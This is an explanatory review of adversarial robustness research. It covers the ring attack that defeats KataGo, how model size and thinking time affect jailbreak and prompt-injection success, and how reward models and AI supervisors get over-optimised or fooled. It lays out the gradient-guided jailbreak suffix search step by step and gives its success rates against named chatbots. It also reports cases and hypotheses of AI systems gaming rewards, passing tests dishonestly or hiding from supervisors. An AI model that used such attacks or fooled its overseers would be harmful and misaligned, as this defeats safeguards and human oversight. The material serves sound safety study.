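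KataGo also checks its initial evaluation by searching through possible continuations before each move. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits", and at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker can only place a stone or pass.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required sending positions to the network but not access to its weights. The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

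The first adversary, trained with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

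The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version of KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. More search therefore helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, not by being the stronger player.

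The adversary did not transfer well to other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The ring trick transferred much better. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

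A system can be far better than any human on average and still, in the worst case, make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But their method has the same form as training a model against a fixed AI supervisor, because in both, one network stays fixed while another learns whatever beats it.

### Three defences of Go programs

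KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which a ring was under attack. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The table gives the results of newly trained adversaries. The compute column includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

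| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's compute, as a share of the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 5% | 81% |
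| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

(On the same scale, Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10% of KataGo's compute, not 14%.)

The 91% result against KataGo came from a new trick that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This trick worked less well when KataGo searched more. The other wins against KataGo used variants of the ring. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both kinds of attack to KataGo's training, but a further variant still won 75% of games against the May version.

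In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training the program to beat it. After each round the program beat the latest adversary in most games, given enough search, but a new adversary could usually win. One that Tseng and colleagues trained separately, with 5% of the program's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The defence also made the program worse at ordinary Go, where it lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it started from.

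The third defence tested whether the vulnerability came from the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups of stones that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to a ring attack. The 467% in the table looks high because this program had much less training than KataGo, and most of the adversary's compute had gone into the original attack.

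Both types of network have the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only itself may never reach the positions it needs to correct its mistake. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better.

Adversarial training made Go programs harder to attack, especially when they searched more. It reliably stopped any fixed adversary but did not eliminate worst-case failures. An amateur can defend against the ring trick by capturing the stones inside the ring first, but none of the defended programs learned to do this reliably, despite training on many examples.

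### Model size and language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the largest controlled study of how a language model's size affects its robustness. It covers two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests use the models as classifiers, for example to detect spam emails. The main attack adds ten tokens, chosen using gradients, to the end of the text. Howe and colleagues count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful attacks.

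Without defensive training, model size had no consistent effect on robustness. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack was more successful against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size seemed to make no difference.

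In one test, larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training that chat models receive, since larger models learn more from each adversarial example. If they are right, size helps mainly by making defensive training more effective. This would fit the results for image classifiers, where size helped only with adversarial training.

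Greater capability can also help the attacker. In 2024, Anil and others attacked models with long prompts full of examples of a model misbehaving, and the attack often worked better on larger models that accept longer prompts. A model that learns well from examples in its prompt will also learn from examples an attacker puts there.

Comparisons between models from different developers are weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models with between 12 billion and a trillion parameters on 100 harmful requests each. The attack uses another language model to run up to six conversations at once, drop the unpromising ones and adapt its approach in the rest. It succeeded on at least 96% of requests for six of the models, including the smallest, Gemma 3, and one of the two largest, Kimi K2.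 The rank correlation between model size and attack success was only −0.12. Two open models from OpenAI allow a fairer comparison. The attack succeeded on 78% of requests for the 20-billion-parameter model and 73% for the 120-billion-parameter one, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 requests each.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models tended to be more robust, but the correlation of −0.64 was not statistically significant. With only seven models, it would have to reach about 0.79 in magnitude, so the study can't show whether size matters. The results also depend heavily on how successful attacks are identified. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 40.8% when measured by searching replies for refusal phrases, but 18.4% when a language model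 judged the replies.

Both comparisons show that a large model can be easy to attack. Neither includes a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they don't show how robust the most heavily defended models are.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

When Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers on attacked texts, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total because each round used more. They were also more robust to attacks that differed from those in training. After training on tokens added to the end of a text, larger models largely resisted tokens inserted near the end, but no model reliably resisted tokens added to the beginning.

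Attackers gain from compute too, and their success rate rose smoothly as they spent more. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much attack compute $A$ is needed for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the results lie roughly on straight lines, which corresponds to

$$A\approx c\,D^{s},$$

where $c$ and $s$ are constants for a given model size. The slope $s$ was below 1 at every size on the spam task. If it were 0.5 (an invented value), a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. In this sense the attacker has the advantage.

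However, attackers needed more compute against larger models for the same amount of defensive training. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters, one type of attack and one type of defence.

The slope also doesn't show which side has the resources to continue. A developer trains the model once, while a spammer using the attack by Howe and colleagues would need a separate search for every email. An attacker who finds a general trick, like the ring in Go, can reuse it in every game. The defender may also need compute to find attacks. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as teaching the program to resist them.

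Young's experiment shows that an attack can become many times more expensive and still be cheap. Testing all 100 requests took 893 queries on Mistral Large 3 and 24,456 on OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model, about 27 times as many (counting calls to the attacking and judging models). The attack still succeeded on 78% of requests for the OpenAI model. The whole study cost about \$2,400 and produced 839 successful jailbreaks, or less than \$3 each. If every query cost the same, a success against the OpenAI model cost about \$8.

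These success rates may be somewhat too high. DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main judge and one of the targets. A second classifier, run on 500 conversations, gave different results from the main judge in about a fifth of them and found fewer successes.

### The effect of thinking time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra time helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. They did no adversarial training for the tasks.

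In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Some attacks filled the block with examples of wrong answers, and others had a second language model revise the text up to 25 times. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model spent longer thinking. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in a web page. Thinking longer also improved accuracy on images altered to fool another model.

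An experiment with 40 human testers shows how a system can be more robust in one of the three senses but not in another. The testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules without knowing which of five levels of thinking time it was using.

| Measure | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
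| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Fixed prompts worked about half as often at the highest level as at the lowest, and finding a new prompt that worked took about twice as many attempts. But the testers found 20 successful prompts at every level, so attacks were still possible even at the highest.

Thinking longer can help a model apply a rule, but it did not help when the rules were ambiguous. If the attacking model could rephrase a harmful request freely, it succeeded within a few tries at every level of thinking time. It often removed any sign of bad intent, so answering arguably broke no rule. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the grader's standards and OpenAI's policies more than a lack of robustness. That seems partly right, but the attacker may still get useful information.

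Attackers can also interfere with a model's thinking. One prompt made o1-mini think much less, which made it easier to fool, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest thinking than in typical cases at the same setting. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, but harder cases might also cause both the long thinking and the failure. A monitor could at least flag unusually short or long thinking.

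Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the limit on thinking from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. The share of trials in which it protected a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to about 80%. The prompts stated explicitly what to ignore or protect, so again the model had a clear rule to apply. Extra thinking made little difference on harmful requests.

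The result reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for failures in the reasoning text instead of the final answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of injection tests with no sign of the injected instruction in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something it shouldn't. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance of revealing it would be about 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000. This matters if the attacker wants the secret and can read the reasoning, but it matters less for injected instructions, which a model can mention without obeying. Hiding the reasoning does not remove the risk entirely, because some models use outside tools while they reason.

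Young's results for harmful requests are more favourable to thinking. The attack succeeded on 97% of requests for Kimi K2 but only 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and the average number of conversation turns rose from 1.6 to 17.2. This is a single pair of models, released separately, so differences in their training may explain part of the gap. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that results may vary so much between models because extra thinking adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, whatever their size. If so, thinking time is a poor substitute for adversarial training and works best when added to it.

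The benefit also depends on whether the attacker has adapted to reasoning models. Young cites an attack that takes over a model's visible reasoning and lowers its refusal rate from 98% to below 2%. The attack in Young's own study was designed before it was tested on Kimi K2 Thinking and doesn't target the reasoning, so an attacker who did target it might achieve well over the 42%.

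## Why an AI supervisor must withstand optimisation, from 2022

Training a model to raise another model's score can exploit that other model's errors even if nobody intends an attack. The argument that this threatens AI supervision has four steps:

1. People cannot check everything that advanced AI systems produce, so developers use helper models to train, grade or watch them.
2. Developers often train the supervised system to get good verdicts from a helper.
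3. This training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they score well because they are good or because the helper is wrong.
4. An error that is very rare among ordinary outputs can therefore become common during training and determine much of what the system learns.

Suppose a reward model works well except that it gives its highest scores to one kind of worthless answer, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's outputs. A test on 1,000 random outputs would probably miss it. Now suppose the developer has the chatbot write many answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. With 1,000 answers per question, about 10% of the kept answers are worthless, and with 10,000, about 63% are. The reward model hasn't changed, but keeping only the highest-scoring answer makes its rare error much more common among the kept answers.

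This doesn't show that every helper will fail. Training may stop before it finds the error, or someone may notice the error and correct the helper. People disagree mainly about how much protection that gives.

### Which approaches depend most on the helper

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Some of its researchers had worked on the attack on KataGo, which made them doubt that greater capability would protect helper models. They rated five approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. Training that rewards the exploit is enough to create an incentive, even if the system has no goals of its own.

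| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score highly. If the score comes from a reward model, the model being trained can get a high score by fooling the reward model. Scalable oversight gives the judge more help but has the same problem. In a debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. The opposing argument may help a human judge see through a misleading answer, but training still rewards an argument that fools both the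 judge and any model assisting them.

In imitation learning, the system learns to match examples of human work, so it isn't trained to get a better verdict from a helper. The closest it comes to exploiting a helper is memorising the examples, which is fairly harmless. But its performance levels off at about the human level, and developers usually want better.

Imitative iterated distillation and amplification starts with a model that imitates people, has it answer harder questions by asking copies of itself smaller ones, and trains a new model to imitate the result. The system has little incentive to exploit its copies, because it does worse if its questions mislead them. But its ability to exploit them is high, because it has information about its own weaknesses, which the copies share. One misleading answer could also affect every answer that depends on it.

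These ratings are subjective, and developers often combine approaches. A chatbot typically learns from examples first and then trains against a reward model, so the low rating for imitation covers only the first stage of its training. FAR.AI worried less about weaknesses in the main system than in its helpers, because a well-intentioned main system might repair its own weaknesses, whereas an exploited helper can give the main system bad intentions.

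The researchers also estimated when, if ever, robustness would be solved. They set a low bar, counting it as solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could still trick a system into handing over 10% more than it should in a trade. They gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the whole economy), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be.

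An early solution would need a sudden insight or much faster progress than in the previous decade. They thought a later one more likely because an economy that depends on AI would spend far more on security, and AI could do some of the research. Cryptography is a precedent, since code-breakers kept winning for decades before designers found ciphers that have so far resisted attack. The problem might also never be solved, because advances in machine learning help attackers too, and human intelligence has not made people immune to manipulation.

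The last two outcomes have a combined probability of 80%, and in both the helpers are still exploitable when developers need them to train the first transformative systems. These figures date from early 2023, and no calculation supports them. But the worry doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because doubling the chance of an early solution would still leave a 60% chance that the helpers are vulnerable.

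### How over-optimisation was first measured

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising a supervisor's score after true quality has stopped rising or started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how fast this happens. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true quality. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold score.

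They used reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. They measured how far each method moved the language model from the original by the KL divergence $D$ between the new and original distributions of answers.

For best-of-$n$, the divergence has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by their reward-model score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank $u$, while the best of $n$ answers has probability density $nu^{n-1}$. If there are no ties, the divergence is

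$$D=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Writing $d=\sqrt{D}$ for the distance, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ gives the following results.

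| Answers per question | Divergence $D$ | Distance $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

True quality peaks at about 147 answers per question and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. A developer who watched only that score would think quality was still improving. The fall is gradual, and on this curve quality would not return to its starting level until about 24 million answers per question.

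Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood optimisation better. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

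Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger language model exploits its reward model more. When they replaced a model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was about the same. They compared only two sizes, and neither model could have planned to manipulate its supervisor, so this is weak evidence about much stronger systems.

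### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. For an answer with score $s$, the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. A higher score still tends to mean a better answer.

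Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may have learned to prefer length. Optimisation would then produce answers longer than any in the training data, even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error mostly explains $\beta$. Adversarial images are similar, because a search also finds inputs on which the patterns the model learned no longer hold.

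The gold-model experiment leaves out answers that fool the judge, because it defines true quality as the gold model's score. Human raters do get fooled, as when a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so.

### How much extra data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much true quality a given number of comparisons can add. In their mathematical model, the qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and gives no information about the rest. The comparisons can at most identify the best answer they cover, and the best of many normal draws is only slightly better than the best of a few.

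They also show that a system within divergence $K$ of the original can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its supervisor is. Together, the two limits give

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that any one answer is relevant to a new question. The formula suggests letting the divergence grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

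To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The peak gain in true quality followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. The exact shape is uncertain because $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Curves that grow with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

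So a developer can't easily prevent over-optimisation by collecting more data in advance. The result doesn't cover comparisons that people make during training on the system's current outputs. Those could be much more useful, because they can target errors that training has just exposed.

### Whether retraining the helper is enough

In an online discussion of FAR.AI's paper in 2023, one critic argued that such retraining makes the problem much less serious. When the system starts to exploit its reward model, the exploits appear among the outputs that people compare. People mark them down, and the next version of the reward model stops rewarding them. The reward model only has to be right about what the system currently produces, not about every possible output. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more human feedback (lower sample efficiency), which companies have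 good commercial reasons to fix.

A simple example shows when this works. Suppose again that 1 in 10,000 outputs contains an exploit, and that its share doubles with each training update. After $t$ updates the share is

$$\frac{2^t}{10{,}000},$$

which is 41% after 12 updates and 82% after 13. (The growth would really slow down near the end, which could delay the halfway point by about one update.) A person who checks 100 random outputs after each update would expect to see about one exploit at the seventh, when the share is 1.28%. That leaves about six updates in which to correct the reward model before the exploit fills more than half of all outputs.

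Even someone who checks only 10 outputs at the tenth update would expect to see an example of the exploit. Its fast growth makes it both dangerous and easy to find, so the critic seems right about exploits that people recognise.

Suppose the person recognises only 1 exploit in 100. In a batch of 100 outputs, they would recognise an average of 0.41 exploits at the twelfth update and 0.82 at the thirteenth, when the exploit has already taken over. If they never recognise it, more checks won't help. They may even prefer the exploit to an honest answer, and then each round of retraining makes the reward model favour it more.

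The critic accepted that people must not be fooled, but saw this as a separate problem from the robustness of AI systems. That is fair for reward models in general, but much less reassuring for scalable oversight, which developers use for work that people can't judge unaided. A person might miss a subtle flaw in a long proof, and so might the AI helper that was supposed to point it out.

### What repeated retraining achieved

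Gao and colleagues' curves predict how much retraining should help. Suppose a developer splits reinforcement learning over a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

With the invented values of 1 and 0.25 and a distance of 10, one round gives a gain of 4.2 and four rounds give 7.7. Each doubling of the rounds adds about 1.7, so each extra round adds less than the one before. This pattern can't continue forever, because the formula breaks down when each round covers a very short distance.

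*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining directly. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters for four rounds, and in each round a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled fresh answers to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation tended to decrease each round, but in most versions of the method the improvements shrank after the third round, and in every version some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

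This supports the critic's main claim, but under favourable conditions. The gold model both supplied the labels and defined true quality, so the labeller could never be wrong. The trained model was also very small by current standards.

People also disagree about whether briefly rewarding an exploit does lasting harm. The critic expected such exploits to produce useless outputs, not dangerous ones, and thought later feedback would remove them. A defender of the paper worried that rewarding an exploit might strengthen a part of the system that works against its supervisor, and that later corrections might teach this part to hide better.

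Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that early mistakes can last. Starting each round from the original model was reliable, but systems that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. This shows that a better reward model won't always undo the effects of training with a worse one. It isn't evidence of hiding, since a model can get stuck without hiding anything.

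The number of corrections needed also matters. A moderate number may be enough if each one teaches the reward model to reject a whole class of exploits, but the number could grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task if the model has to be trained on nearly every variant. Nine rounds of adversarial training in Go left the program open to new attacks, which suggests that corrections don't always generalise well. However, a new adversary searched for those attacks, while a reward model in training only has to handle the outputs of one system that changes gradually.

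The critic also pointed to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in such methods as well. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. The model can still learn misleading patterns from the comparisons, such as a preference for length.

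### Helpers that can answer "I don't know"

A helper might not need to judge every output correctly if it can recognise the ones it can't judge. People who use scalable oversight already have to deal with questions they can't answer. A helper could learn to answer "I don't know" when it can't judge an output, including an adversarial one, and pass it to a more careful process, such as a debate or a team of experts.

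This may be easier than full robustness, because the helper doesn't have to find the right verdict. But it still has to notice that something is wrong, which is similar to the task the detectors failed at in 2017. Training can defeat a helper in much the same way, by favouring outputs that it confidently misjudges.

In the doubling example, suppose the helper abstains on 99% of exploits and the system gets no reward for those. The remaining exploits make up 1 in 1,000,000 outputs, and if their share doubles at each update, they pass half of all outputs after 19 updates instead of 13. The helper therefore delays the failure by only six updates, which helps only if people can recognise the remaining exploits and correct the helper.

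Abstention also has drawbacks. If training produces a million honest outputs and the helper abstains on 1% of them, the more careful process must evaluate 10,000. If a developer instead gives a low score whenever the helper abstains, the system may learn to avoid difficult but valuable work.

### Training, testing and deployment

How much optimisation a supervisor faces depends on how people use its verdicts. In training, each verdict changes the supervised system a little, a failed attempt has almost no penalty, and the process can repeat millions of times.

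When developers use a supervisor only to test a finished system, the system gets no direct reward for passing. Some optimisation still gets in because developers act on the results. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of flawed models, and a company keeps adjusting a flawed model and testing it again. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 flawed versions passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%.$$

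The company has selected a model that fools the test, even though nobody trained it to do so. This is more likely if the model was expensive, because the company will be reluctant to abandon it after one failure. A system that knows about the tests and has long-term goals might also try to pass them dishonestly, though it would have little opportunity for trial and error. This is why auditing tools have a medium rating for incentive and a low one for ability.

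In general, a deployed system that has few attempts and risks getting caught is a weaker attacker than a training process.

### Approaches that tolerate faulty helpers

FAR.AI thought designing schemes that still work when a helper fails was more promising than making every helper robust. Many researchers had already worked on robustness with modest success, while few had worked on tolerating failures. The idea resembles limiting what each program on a computer may do, so that a flaw in one does less damage.

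Developers can keep auditing tools out of training and stop the main system from querying them, which gives it fewer chances to learn their weaknesses. They can also use several checks that work in different ways, so that one may catch what another misses. The benefit of using several checks is limited, however, because adversarial inputs often transfer between models and a search can target several checks at once.

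Developers can also undo the effects of an exploit by correcting the helper, returning the main system to a version saved before the exploit appeared, and training it again. The system then doesn't keep what it learned from the exploit, and the helper only has to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly. Wolf and colleagues had success restarting from the original model, which supports this idea, though repeated training takes more computation.

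The simplest precaution is to optimise less. In the best-of-$n$ example, choosing from 10 answers per question gives 83% of the maximum gain with about a third of the divergence. But to know where true quality peaks, a developer needs an independent measure of it, which is hardest to get for the tasks where people most depend on AI supervisors.

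## Attacks on language models and models that read images, from 2023

People could get early chatbots to break their rules by inventing a role or an innocent reason for a request. Automated searches had been finding inputs that fool image classifiers for ten years, but they mostly failed against chatbots until mid-2023. Since then, researchers have automated many kinds of attack on language models, and attackers have also been able to use images against models that read them.

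Some of these attacks are meant to produce harmful compliance, in which a model gives help that its developer trained it to refuse. Others are meant only to cause errors, such as a wrong answer or a false description of a picture. A high success rate for one kind of attack is weak evidence about the other, and some of the highest rates from 2026 are only for causing errors.

### Why text is harder to search than pixels

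An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255 and check whether the change helped. Text cannot be changed this gradually, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed list. The gradient still shows how the loss would change if a token's internal vector moved slightly, but the moved vector almost never matches a real token. The attacker has to switch to a different token, whose vector is often so far away that the gradient predicts the effect poorly. Trying every combination is also impossible, since a list of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ ways to fill 20 positions.

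*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid toxic language, and found them weak. Each attack could choose up to 30 tokens, and the better one produced toxic output in at most 8% of cases.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether the better attack's failure against Vicuna was evidence that Vicuna was robust. They built test cases that they knew had a solution, having already found one by brute force on GPT-2, a small older model. The attack solved only 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could choose ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness, and they conjectured that a better search would succeed.

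Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published such a search a month later. It adds a suffix $s$ of 20 tokens to a harmful request $x$ and looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with an agreeing phrase $a$:

$$\min_s\;-\log p(a\mid x,s).$$

The search targets only the opening because a model that has begun to agree usually carries on. Let $u_v$ be the internal vector of token $v$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at position $i$. Replacing token $w$ at that position with token $v$ should change the loss by about $g_i\cdot(u_v-u_w)$. The search uses this estimate as follows:

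1. For each of the 20 positions, list the 256 replacements with the best estimates.
2. Pick 512 single replacements at random from these lists.
3. Run the model on all 512 and keep the one with the lowest loss.
4. Repeat 500 times.

The gradient narrows 640,000 possible replacements to 5,120, and running the model corrects the gradient's mistakes. The new search got Llama 2 to output an exact harmful string in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for an older method that chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there.

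One suffix can also work for many requests. Zou and colleagues developed a suffix on 25 harmful requests, and it worked on 98% of 100 new ones for Vicuna. Another suffix worked on 84% of the new requests for Llama 2. They then tested suffixes developed on open models against closed models, using 388 requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
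| One suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why suffixes found on it worked so well on GPT-3.5. Longer searches did not always help. In one search, success on the closed models rose during the first half and then fell, although the loss on the open models kept improving. The suffix had begun to overfit to quirks of the open models, much as a chatbot can overfit to quirks of its reward model.

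These suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter can catch many of them by flagging improbable text. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches for natural-sounding text instead, and accepts any reply with the intended meaning rather than one fixed opening. Its reported success rate averages 99.71% across 26 open models. Ordinary safety training seems to give little protection against an attacker who has the weights.

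### Attacks by other models and by people

Attackers who see only a model's replies can use another language model to search for a prompt that works. The attacking model writes a version of the request, reads the refusal and tries again. A more elaborate form tries several rewrites at each step and drops those that a scoring model rates as unpromising. These attacks need far fewer queries than the gradient-guided search, which used 256,000. One recent test allowed 12 rounds in each of eight parallel attempts, or at most 96 rounds per request.

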